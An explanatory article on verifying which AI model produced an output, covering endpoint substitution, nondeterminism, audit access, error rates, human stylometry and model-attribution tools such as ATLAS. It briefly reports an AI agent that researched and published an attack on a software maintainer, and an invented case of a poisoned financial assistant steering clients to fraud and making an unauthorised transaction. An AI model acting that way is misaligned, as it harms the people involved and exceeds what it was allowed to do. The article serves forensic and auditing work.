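# Verifying which AI model produced an output: stylometry, fingerprints, watermarks, records and proofs

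## What it means to identify the model behind an output

Model identification is the task of establishing which artificial intelligence model produced a particular text, answer or action. Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. A model's weights, billions of numbers set during training and then fixed, store what it has learned. Few users have the weights themselves. The rest send requests over the internet to an endpoint, a server address that returns responses presented as coming from a named model. The provider is whoever runs the model and sells or gives access to it. This may be the developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a hosting company running weights that a developer has published for anyone to use.

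The name on an endpoint is a claim by its provider that the customer cannot check directly. The claim is usually true. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Of those endpoints, 92 answered like the model they advertised. Unofficial resellers appear less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check.

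### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone with a finished text may ask which model wrote it, and may have only the text as evidence. Someone paying for a service may ask which model the endpoint is serving now, and can send it as many queries as the budget allows. Someone investigating an incident may ask which model took a past action, and has to rely on whatever records exist from that time.

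Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If an analyst shows convincingly that a text came from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, the finding does not identify the endpoint or company that ran the model, because anyone with enough hardware can run those weights. Similarly, an auditor who establishes what an endpoint serves this afternoon has not established what it served last month. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new model on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. Hosts of open models make similar changes. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the "DeepSeek-V3" endpoint of the hosting company Together AI served a later release, V3-0324, from March 2025, and that the endpoint was gone when the researchers went to repeat their measurements.

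Past actions are the hardest of the three. In February 2026 an AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it act as well as write) published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the maintainer reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator said they had switched among models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The only activity logs covered what the agent did on GitHub, the code-sharing site. An analyst could attribute the article's prose to some model and test every endpoint now on sale, and still not know which model decided to research and publish the attack. Neither result would rule out that the operator ordered it, a possibility the maintainer put at 20%.

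Knowing that a customer used a particular model does not establish that it wrote a given reply, because even an honest provider can answer under one name with two models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that safety filters may block a request to Claude Fable, the company's most capable generally available model, and that a less capable Opus model may then reply. Anthropic's apps label which model answered, while customers who call the model from their own software have to switch the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the benchmark tasks, and the firm published a blended score. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic agreed to show the switch for requests about building frontier models only after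 complaints.

Whether a machine produced a text is a separate, less specific question than which model produced it. The EU's duty to mark generated content concerns the first question, and a mark that shows AI origin need not name a model.

### Levels of identity

"Which model?" can also mean several things at once, from the company down to the settings in force on the day.

| Level | What it settles | What can still differ |
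|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which organisation ran the model | Every model that organisation offers |
| Family | Which developer's series, such as Llama or Claude | Size, release date, price tier |
| Version | One fixed set of weights released under a name | Whether a host has altered them |
| Variant | Quantised weights (stored at lower precision to save memory) or fine-tuned weights (changed by further training) | Instructions and settings |
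| Configuration | Reasoning and randomness settings, and the system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the user's message | Server load and hardware |

Broader categories, such as a model's family, are easier to identify than the exact model. With five one-word answers, Parikh's method picked the exact model out of 94 in 28.1% of trials and the right family in 39.9%. With forty answers, the figures were 92.5% and 96.0%. But a family match may be of little use, since members of one family can differ in important ways (*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, 2026).

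The bottom rows cause the most disagreement. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 of the 96 stood out. Eighteen of those 22 were still identified as the model they claimed to be. One source of difference was the reasoning setting, which controls whether a model works through a question before answering. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls. All but one of the 15 were identified as DeepSeek V4 Flash, yet a customer moving between them could fairly complain of getting something else. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that measurements reflect a combination of provider, model, task and time.

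Model names identify some of these levels more precisely than others. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each model ID stands for one fixed set of weights. For older models, Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases, which point to the latest dated release. The promise does not cover the request router, safety filters or sampling logic around the weights, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to them occasionally change behaviour.

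How far down the table an inquiry must go depends on who is asking. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a product on someone's model, needs the version, variant and configuration, because its test results for one combination are weak evidence about another. An auditor needs whatever level the claim being checked refers to. If a provider advertises 8-bit weights, the auditor has to test for the variant. Some providers on OpenRouter declare no precision, which leaves the auditor no claim to check at that level. A regulator first needs the organisation accountable for an incident and then the version, since the same weights are probably running elsewhere. A court needs whatever level the parties dispute, as it was at a particular time in the past. A defamation claim may depend on who operated the system, while a claim that a supplier delivered a cheaper model than the contract named may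 depend on the variant.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score for each token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a token has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same output.

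In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can flip the choice, and everything after that token may then diverge. In one experiment that Parikh cites, the open model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct replies to 1,000 requests at temperature zero. Callers of the newest closed models often cannot set the temperature anyway. OpenAI does not allow it for GPT-6 Astra, and in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to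 leave the setting out.

A single reply that differs from an earlier one is very weak evidence that the model has changed. Sound tests compare patterns over many replies. They must also distinguish a new model from a new setting, which the mathematics makes a little easier. If the weights are fixed, changing the temperature sharpens or flattens the output probabilities along one predictable curve. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that a different model changes the underlying scores, which generally moves the probabilities off that curve.

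### Levels of access

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on their level of access. At the lowest level, they have only a fixed sample of text and can't request more. At the next level, which the auditing literature calls black-box access, they can query an endpoint. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. However, a provider could send an auditor's requests to one model and ordinary customers' requests to another. When the model's identity is in doubt, the paper therefore goes too far in claiming that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

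Some endpoints also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. With these, a single reply shows which other tokens the model was likely to choose, which an investigator would otherwise have to estimate by repeating the prompt many times. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts such information as grey-box access. Log-probabilities are becoming less available for closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude never had it, and GPT-6 Astra lacks it too.

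An investigator who holds a model's weights can run it and compare its behaviour directly with the disputed output. Anybody can do this with an open model, but only the developer and its partners can do it with a closed one. The last kind of access is the provider's cooperation, which includes its logs, its deployment history and its willingness to run an old version again. Without that cooperation, investigators can lose access to a closed model when it is retired. A customer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut off access to the August 2025 releases of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026. After that date outsiders cannot query those versions through the ordinary service, though OpenAI says that developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

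Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has its logs, its prompts and the record of which tools the assistant used, but no weights. The provider has the weights and the training data, and can trace the behaviour to poisoned examples. The regulator has transcripts and a reported version name, and learns later that the provider has already updated the model. Any test the regulator now runs depends on the assumption that the model being tested is the one that did the harm. They argue that the missing element is "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the version, configuration and context that produced it.

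### Error rates and what a match is worth

Every method that infers identity from behaviour makes mistakes, and two numbers describe them. The false positive rate is how often a test identifies a model, or reports a substitution, when it should not. Power, also called the true positive rate, is how often the test detects what it is meant to detect. The probability that a particular finding is right depends on both rates and on how plausible the finding was before the test.

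How often a test is right when it attributes a text to a model depends on how common that model's texts are in the collection. Suppose a test flags 95% of the texts Model X wrote and 1% of the texts it did not write. If a company uses twenty models equally, X wrote about 100 of every 2,000 texts. The test flags 95 of those and wrongly flags 19 of the other 1,900, so 95 of the 114 flagged texts are X's, or about 83%. Now suppose the same test is used on a large mixed collection in which X wrote only 1 text in 1,000. Out of 100,000 texts, it again flags 95 of X's 100, but it also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged texts are X's, or about 9%.

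The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting odds. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis, which here is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so 1 to 19 becomes 5 to 1, and 1 to 999 becomes roughly 1 to 10.5. An expert on the test can supply the ratio, but the starting odds have to come from the rest of the case, such as which models the suspect had an account with.

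A second match of the same strength would raise the 9% to about 90%, provided that the two tests err independently. Often they will not, because whatever misled the first test, such as a hidden system prompt, is still present during the second. Parikh cites measurements in which two statistical tests of endpoints rejected honest models 67% and 53% of the time when the provider had added a system prompt. At a false positive rate of 67%, even perfect power would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so a rejection would be very weak evidence. An error rate holds for the conditions under which it was measured, which also matters in litigation because US federal judges weigh a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit it (Mikros 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*).

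Published accuracies also depend on the list of candidate models. Closed-set attribution must choose one of the listed candidates, so its answer is always wrong if the true source is not listed. Open-set attribution can also answer "none of these", which makes the task harder. Parikh reports that FLIPS, a method that recognises models by the random-looking strings of digits they produce, identified 96% of 237 model configurations in the closed setting and 90% in the open one. Parikh's own 92.5% is a closed-set figure, so it applies to a customer who knows that the model must be one of the 94, but not to somebody with an anonymous text of unknown origin.

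## How forensic linguists attribute a text to a human author

A linguist trying to identify who wrote a threatening email or a suicide note usually has the disputed text and some known writing by each suspect. Some linguists work stylistically, reading everything closely and noting whatever stands out in that case. Others use stylometry, deciding in advance what to measure and using a computer to count it.

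A single unusual phrase can sometimes be enough to identify an author. *Who Wrote This?* (Ainsworth and Juola, 2019) describes an Illinois kidnapping in which the ransom note mentioned a "devil strip". The linguist Roger Shuy recognised this as a term used around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between pavement and kerb. Only one of the suspects came from Akron, and he was the kidnapper. But most disputed texts contain no such phrase, and a regional word can only suggest where the author is from. Stylometry therefore relies on features that every text contains.

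### How distinctive one person's language is

Both approaches assume that people have stable habits of language that differ from other people's. Linguists call one person's version of a language an idiolect. Malcolm Coulthard, a founder of forensic linguistics, holds that every native speaker has one and that it shows in their choices of words and constructions. Ainsworth and Juola accept this but concede that nobody can prove idiolects are unique, because that would require analysing every speaker alive. They add that most cases don't need such proof. If only four people had access to the computer that sent an email, the analyst only has to tell those four apart. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, makes a similar distinction between features that separate two particular writers and features that would pick one writer out of a whole population, which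 takes far more evidence to establish.

In *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026) use a theory about memory to argue that no two people have exactly the same grammar. According to the theory, when people use a sequence of words often enough, they come to store it as a single unit and produce it without thinking, like any other practised skill. Which sequences they store depends on what they have read, heard and written. For example, one academic might habitually write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that".

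Grant thinks much authorship research treats style as too fixed. People adapt their language to the audience and the occasion, and Grant cites a study of Twitter users by David Bamman and colleagues as evidence. The features that distinguished men's tweets from women's also picked out women whose followers were mostly men. There is also evidence from emails at the energy company Enron that some people's writing is more distinctive than others'. The experiments described below support the view that people have stable habits within one kind of writing. They can't establish that each person's style is unique, because a test on pairs of authors shows only that most pairs differ.

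Attribution also assumes that one person chose the words. The literary scholar Harold Love divided authorship into four jobs: supplying the sources, composing the sentences, revising them, and signing the result. A different person can do each job. Grant thinks it is reasonable to assume a single writer for a sexually explicit message, but less reasonable for a commercial extortion letter or a defamatory blog post.

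### Counting common words

The founding study in stylometry concerned the Federalist papers, essays published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Sentence length could not distinguish the two men because their averages were almost equal. In 1963 and 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published work that instead compared how often each man used function words, the small grammatical words such as "by", "also" and "upon". Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly used it at all.

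Function words are useful because writers need them whatever the subject. An article about the Supreme Court will contain "court" and "opinion" whoever writes it, while the rate of "upon" depends much more on the writer. Writers also choose function words largely without noticing, which should make them harder to fake.

Mosteller and Wallace used Bayesian odds to combine the evidence. For each word's count in a disputed paper, they calculated a likelihood ratio between Hamilton and Madison. They multiplied the starting odds by all these ratios, and the final odds favoured Madison. Grant points out that they were mainly interested in comparing statistical methods and wanted a case study for it. The case was easy by forensic standards, with two candidates and plenty of known writing by both in the same genre.

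In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a simpler measure that can handle many candidates. It starts with the most common words in a collection of texts. For each word $i$, the analyst calculates the average frequency $\mu_i$ across the collection and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. If the word has frequency $f_i(D)$ in text $D$, its standardised score is

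$$z_i(D) = \frac{f_i(D) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Delta is the average gap between the scores of the disputed text $Q$ and a candidate's known writing $K$, over $n$ words:

$$\Delta(Q,K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(Q) - z_i(K) \right|.$$

Suppose a word averages 10 uses per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 2. If the disputed text has 14 and the candidate's writing has 12, the standardised scores are 2 and 1, and the word contributes a difference of 1. Without standardising, "the" would outweigh all the other words because it is so common. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author of those listed. Burrows found the method comparatively accurate for texts of more than about 1,500 words, and useful mainly for shortening the list of candidates when texts were shorter. It did worst on texts in a genre unusual for their author. It is a closed-set method,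 so it always ranks one candidate first, even if the true author is not on the list.

### Fragments and impostors

Later researchers counted n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ neighbouring items. "It was the" is a word 3-gram, and the letters and spaces within it form many character n-grams. Character n-grams capture spelling, word endings, punctuation and common phrases. They often work well but can be hard to interpret. The fragment "f th" occurs in both "of the", which is a matter of grammar, and "grief therapy", which is a matter of topic. An expert who tells a jury that two texts share such fragments will struggle to explain what the writer did.

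Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter designed the Impostors Method for verification, where there is one suspect and the author may be somebody else. The analyst collects texts by other people, the impostors, ideally in the same genre. A computer then picks a random subset of the features and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspect's writing than to any impostor's. It repeats this, commonly a hundred times, with a new random subset each time. If the suspect's writing is consistently the closest, the program attributes the text to the suspect. An accidental resemblance should depend on only a few features and disappear when those are left out.

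Shachar Seidman's variant, the General Impostors Method, won the 2013 authorship competition at PAN, a series of shared tests for text forensics. It compared weighted word frequencies $x$ and $y$ with a measure called Min-Max:

$$\text{similarity}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}.$$

Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. The method's final output is the share of rounds the suspect won. A suspect who wins 80 of 100 rounds does not have an 80% probability of being the author, and the share isn't a likelihood ratio either.

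### From word counts to a likelihood ratio

The linguist Shunichi Ishihara has applied likelihood ratios to text since 2011. In an invented case, Anna is suspected of writing a 500-word anonymous letter. The analyst has 20,000 words of her emails and a million words of emails by comparable people.

| Word | Anna's uses in 20,000 words | Others' uses in 1,000,000 | Expected in 500 words: Anna / others | Found in the letter | Likelihood ratio |
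|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| however | 80 | 1,000 | 2 / 0.5 | 3 | 14.3 |
| but | 120 | 8,000 | 3 / 4 | 5 | 0.65 |
| which | 200 | 6,000 | 5 / 3 | 6 | 2.9 |

The last column uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of scattered events. If the expected count is $a$ for Anna and $b$ for the others, and the letter contains $k$ uses, the ratio is

$$LR = e^{-(a-b)}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k.$$

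For "however", this is $e^{-1.5} \times 4^3$, or about 14.3. "But" counts slightly against Anna, because the letter uses it more often than she does. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 27.

These counts are about 27 times more probable if Anna wrote the letter than if somebody typical of the comparison group did. That doesn't make the odds that she wrote it 27 to 1, because those also depend on the odds before the counts were considered. If she is one of ten equally likely suspects, the odds are 3 to 1 that she wrote it. If she is one of a thousand, they are 37 to 1 against.

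The number also depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose the letter came from a university, where people write "however" three times per thousand words instead of once. The ratio for "however" then falls to 1.4 and the total to 2.7. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the words vary independently, which is doubtful for "however" and "but", since a writer often chooses one instead of the other. The Poisson model assumes that Anna uses each word at a steady rate, but real writers use words in bursts. Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this with a more flexible distribution. A casework system would use many more features, and its developers would need to check that its ratios are about the right size.

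### Comparing grammars

LambdaG, a method proposed by Nini and colleagues, applies the same logic to sequences of words. It first masks the topic by keeping function words and punctuation and replacing most other words with their part of speech, so that "Our meal started with a basket" becomes "Our NOUN started with a NOUN". It then builds a model of the suspect's grammar, which gives the probability of each item based on up to nine items before it. It also builds 100 models from random samples of other people's sentences, each with as many sentences as the suspect's sample.

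Each item in the disputed text then gets a score. If $t_k$ is the item, $t_{<k}$ the items before it, $G_A$ the suspect's grammar model and $G_j$ one of the $r$ reference models, the score is

$$\lambda_G(t_k) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \log \frac{P(t_k \mid t_{<k}; G_A)}{P(t_k \mid t_{<k}; G_j)}.$$

A phrase that everyone uses, such as "of the", scores close to zero. A phrase that the suspect favours and others rarely use scores well above zero. The text's total is the sum of these scores, so the analyst can colour each word by its contribution and see which phrases produced the result. Character n-grams make this difficult.

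The raw total greatly exaggerates the evidence. Nini and colleagues measured this with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a penalty that is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that never gives any information either way. Confident mistakes raise the penalty most. On Enron emails, the raw scores had a penalty of 3.63, which is worse than giving no information. The team then calibrated the scores by rescaling them using cases with known answers, and the penalty fell to 0.43.

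The tests of LambdaG were all in English. Work on other languages includes *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), which combines style measurements with neural representations of text.

### Measured accuracy

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG and seven other methods on twelve collections with 10,904 test cases. In each case, the method had to decide whether a disputed text was by the author of some known writing. The right answer was yes in exactly half, so guessing would score 50%. No author appeared in both the training and the test data. The table covers seven of the twelve collections, with lengths in tokens, which here are roughly words.

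| Collection | Average length: known / disputed | LambdaG accuracy | LambdaG false positive rate | Impostors accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 592 / 754 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 92.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 860 / 868 | 92.1% | 8.1% | 85.6% |
| Enron emails | 763 / 882 | 90.6% | 6.3% | 82.3% |
| Q&A posts, different topics | 2,306 / 2,114 | 87.3% | 6.1% | 68.9% |
| Scientific papers | 1,479 / 2,492 | 78.2% | 18.6% | 77.5% |
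| Yelp reviews | 139 / 167 | 76.5% | 25.4% | 65.0% |
| Reuters news articles | 680 / 942 | 70.5% | 24.2% | 67.6% |

Both the length of a text and the kind of writing affect the results. They were poor for the very short Yelp reviews, but also for the scientific papers, which were among the longest texts. Academic prose leaves less room for personal habit, and on average about 16 years separated each author's two papers. The news articles had often been edited. On the chat logs, a verdict of "same author" has a likelihood ratio of about 21, because the method reached it for 95.5% of same-author pairs and 4.5% of different-author pairs. On the news articles, the ratio for the same verdict is only about 2.7.

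If each author in a test keeps to one topic, a method can score well by recognising topics rather than authors. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) describes making the test progressively harder by comparing different speakers on the same topic, then within the same conversation. Topic is also misleading in the Q&A collection, where same-author pairs are on different topics and different-author pairs share one. LUAR, a neural method that had access to the unmasked words, beat LambdaG on the news articles with 81.2% but scored only 61.4% on the Q&A posts. When Nini and colleagues ran LambdaG without masking the topic words, its accuracy fell on all twelve collections, by up to eight percentage points.

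Comparison texts from the wrong genre similarly reduce accuracy. In earlier work by Oren Halvani, the Impostors Method scored 92% on chat logs when the impostors were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. LambdaG's accuracy on chat logs fell less, by 27 percentage points to about 70%, when its comparison texts were academic papers.

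The PAN competitions have compared methods since 2007, and the results do not show steady progress. Versions of the Impostors Method won in 2013 and 2014, and neural networks won in 2015 and 2020. In 2022 a simple baseline that compared character n-grams beat every entry. A competition win is also a poor guide to performance on other texts. The 2020 winner, AdHominem, scored only between 49% and 67% on Nini and colleagues' twelve collections. Part of the reason may be that the collections were small for adapting a neural network, and that Nini and colleagues had their own method to promote.

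Attribution also gets harder with more candidates. Grant reports searches of web forums for the author of anonymous posts. Given one post, the search placed the right author in its top thirty results 47.9% of the time among 114,000 candidates and 19.2% of the time among 588,000. With fifty posts, those figures rose to 89.7% and 45.1%. Such a shortlist can help investigators find a suspect, but it doesn't prove who wrote the posts.

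Most forensic texts are short. The criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and standard methods work poorly on texts shorter than about 500 words.

### Grant's case for validating protocols

Ainsworth and Juola argue that several stylometric methods already count as scientifically valid, because researchers have tested them on texts of known authorship and published the error rates. They cite a comparison by the legal scholar Lawrence Solan, who imagined two experts, Lucy and Lacy. Lucy uses an algorithm that was right in 88% of tests. Lacy relies on training, experience and 36 markers of style. Lacy may well be more accurate, but a jury can't tell because Lacy has never tested the method.

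The history of a technique called CUSUM supports their insistence on testing. Its inventor, Andrew Morton, claimed that a graph of sentence lengths and short words could show where a second author had inserted material. Defence teams used CUSUM successfully in several British and Irish cases in 1991 and 1992. Five academic studies published between 1992 and 1994 found it seriously flawed.

Grant agrees that experts must test their methods but denies that results from the PAN competitions are enough. The competitions seldom use the kinds of text that turn up in criminal cases, and they score right and wrong answers instead of the weight of the evidence. Their results also don't show whether a method works on the writers and genre in a particular case. With methods based on n-grams, nobody can test each feature beforehand, because the methods generate a new list of features for every case.

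Grant therefore wants researchers to validate protocols, which are written procedures for one type of problem, such as choosing among a few suspects for a short text message. A protocol covers every decision, from whether to accept the case to how to word the conclusion. Several analysts would apply it to texts whose authors are known, and the share they got wrong would be its error rate. In a real case, the analyst would also have to show that the chosen features distinguish between the suspects in that kind of writing. If they don't, the analyst should not use the method, however well it worked elsewhere.

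The results in the table support Grant on the main point. One unchanged method had a false positive rate of 4.5% on chat logs and about 25% on Yelp reviews, so no single error rate describes it. But Grant's programme needs a library of protocols, with realistic test texts for each, and in 2022 Grant knew of no validated protocol to use. Some cases are also too unusual for any library to cover. And if the list of suspects is open, the analyst cannot check the features against an author nobody has thought of.

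### Bias in the analyst

Grant's concern about bias comes partly from personal experience. In August 2004, London's anti-terrorism police told him they would have to release a suspect, Dhiren Barot, within forty hours unless they could prove that he had written a particular document. A hastily gathered team at Scotland Yard, including Grant, compared the document with Barot's known writing. Grant now thinks the analysis was compromised from the start, because the team knew what the police believed, wanted to help, and had no agreed procedure for choosing features. Barot later pleaded guilty. Grant still believes the evidence was strong, but admits that this belief may itself be a result of the bias.

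Even honest experts can be swayed by what they know about a case. In experiments by the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues, some fingerprint examiners contradicted their own earlier judgments when they saw the same prints again with misleading information about the case. Fingerprint laboratories can withhold such details from examiners, but a linguist often can't avoid them because they are in the disputed text itself. Software does not remove the problem, since somebody has to choose the features, the comparison texts and the algorithm.

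Grant's remedy is to divide the work between a case manager and a case analyst. The manager deals with the client, decides whether the texts are good enough to analyse, and withholds the background to the case from the analyst, including which side is paying if possible. The analyst first reads the suspects' known writing and lists the features that distinguish one suspect from another. The list is then fixed, and if there is enough material, the manager tests it on known texts that were held back. The analyst sees the disputed document only after these steps, and so cannot pick features after noticing that they point to the favoured suspect. Grant had worked about twenty cases this way by 2022.

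### When the suspect is a model

A human suspect leaves a limited amount of known writing, often in a different genre from the disputed text. If the suspect is a language model that is still available, an analyst can use it to generate ten thousand emails of the right length on the right subject, and do the same with rival models. The analyst can then measure error rates under conditions close to those of the case, which is rarely possible with human suspects.

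Those samples have to come from the right version of the model, because the model behind a name can change overnight, whereas a person's habits usually drift over years. The analyst also seldom knows what instructions the model received, and different instructions can make the same model write like a solicitor in one reply and a teenager in the next. Nini and colleagues explain stable human habits by what one person has read, heard and practised. That explanation doesn't apply to a model, which has learned from the writing of millions of people, so only experiments on models can show which of their habits persist when the instructions change.

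Different users of a model get text with the same stylistic habits, so correctly attributing a text to the model doesn't identify the user who requested it. If that user then rewrote parts of the text, the wording has two sources, and a method that assumes a single writer may identify neither.

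## Recognising an AI model from the text or code it wrote

Passive attribution means trying to identify a model from its output alone, such as an anonymous article, a fraudulent email or a malicious program. The investigator has no endpoint to query and no logs to check.

Identifying which AI model wrote a text is harder than detecting that a machine wrote it. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one tool on both tasks in *Who's Behind the Text?*, using subjects and model versions that were missing from its training data. The tool caught 97.25% of the machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but picked the right model family out of five 74.27% of the time. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a tool can name the model.

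### Why models leave traces

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from the web, books and public code. Later, developers train it on example replies. After that, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind more likely.

Rival models share much of the material from the first stage of training. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) note that coding models all learn from the same public repositories and can imitate each other's style, which ought to make them hard to tell apart. They suggest that the distinguishing traces come from the later stages, where each developer uses different examples and preferences. They could not test this hypothesis because OpenAI has not published enough about its training.

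The traces are easy to find. Bisztray and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for a C program that prints one line. GPT-4o added comments explaining the print statement and the return value, while GPT-4.1 wrote the same program without comments. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when analysing political claims.

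Models keep some writing habits even under strict instructions. Ko and colleagues told every model to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose. Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's averaged 162. The instructions also banned headings, lists and other markup, so the tool's results can't depend on the formatting that makes many chatbot replies recognisable.

### Classifiers and likelihoods

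Researchers usually exploit such habits by training a neural network as a classifier, using labelled texts from each candidate model. The network learns whatever separates the candidates in those texts, including cues that don't carry over to other kinds of writing. If one model opens its news stories with a place name, a classifier trained on news may rely on that, which won't help it identify which model wrote a patent.

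The alternative is to model how each candidate writes, and then ask which candidate makes the disputed text most probable. LambdaG does this with the grammars of human suspects. Bayes' rule connects the two approaches. For a text $y$ and a source $k$,

$$P(k \mid y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid k).$$

A classifier directly estimates $P(k \mid y)$, the probability that source $k$ produced text $y$. A likelihood method estimates $P(y \mid k)$, the probability of the text given the source, and picks the source with the highest value if all sources are equally plausible beforehand. To do this well, it has to predict every word of its training texts, not just the few that separate one source from another, so Ko and colleagues expected it to hold up better than a classifier when conditions change.

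### How ATLAS works

ATLAS, a tool by Ko and colleagues, starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, which it keeps fixed. It adds a small set of adjustable weights for each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Ko and colleagues trained each set on about 30,000 texts from its family, only to predict the next token. Together, the five sets make up 0.33% of the model. The result is five variants of one open model, each slightly better at predicting one family's prose, and building them doesn't require the weights of GPT or Claude.

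ATLAS then runs the disputed text through all five variants. Variant $k$ gives a probability $p_k(y_t)$ to each token $y_t$ that actually appears, based on the tokens before it. The obvious next step would be to multiply these probabilities and choose the family with the largest product, but then one odd token could outweigh the rest of the text. ATLAS instead gives each family a score for each token that can never exceed 1:

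$$r_{k,t}^{(T)} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\, 1\right)^{1/T}.$$

The score is 1 if family $k$ predicts the token at least as well as every rival, and lower if some rival does better. The constant $T$ softens the ratios and is unrelated to the randomness setting used to generate the text. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over four values of $T$ (1, 2, 4 and 8), then attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

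Suppose a ten-token text came from one of two model families, A or B. A gives nine of the tokens twice the probability that B does, but gives the tenth, an unusual surname, a probability 10,000 times lower. Multiplying the ten ratios gives $2^9/10{,}000$, which favours B by about 20 to 1 because of the surname alone. With capped scores, A averages 0.91 and B 0.77, so the text is attributed to A. In a test with 10,000 training texts per family, capping raised accuracy from 66.95% to 72.07% under the hardest conditions.

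### New versions and new subjects

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called MAABench to test how well attribution holds up over time. They made each prompt from the headline, title or product details of a human text and gave it to all five model families. The training texts were news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, all written by one older version from each family, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests changed the type of text, the model version, or both. The new types were patent abstracts and forum questions, for which the system prompt also changed, telling the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. The new versions were three later releases from each family, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

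| Changed since training | ATLAS: right family | Best of nine rivals | ATLAS as detector: AI texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.72% | 99.58% | 100.00% |
| Subject and system prompt | 97.97% | 95.31% | 99.45% |
| Model version | 84.30% | 71.98% | 99.93% |
| Subject, system prompt and version | 74.27% | 65.27% | 97.25% |

Guessing would score 20%. The bottom row matters most, because an investigator seldom knows what the instructions were or whether the tool was trained on the version that wrote the text. In that row, ATLAS beat the best rival by 9 points but was still wrong about one text in four. Most methods that learn directly from the text score above 99% in the first row, so a buyer who saw only those results would not expect this many errors.

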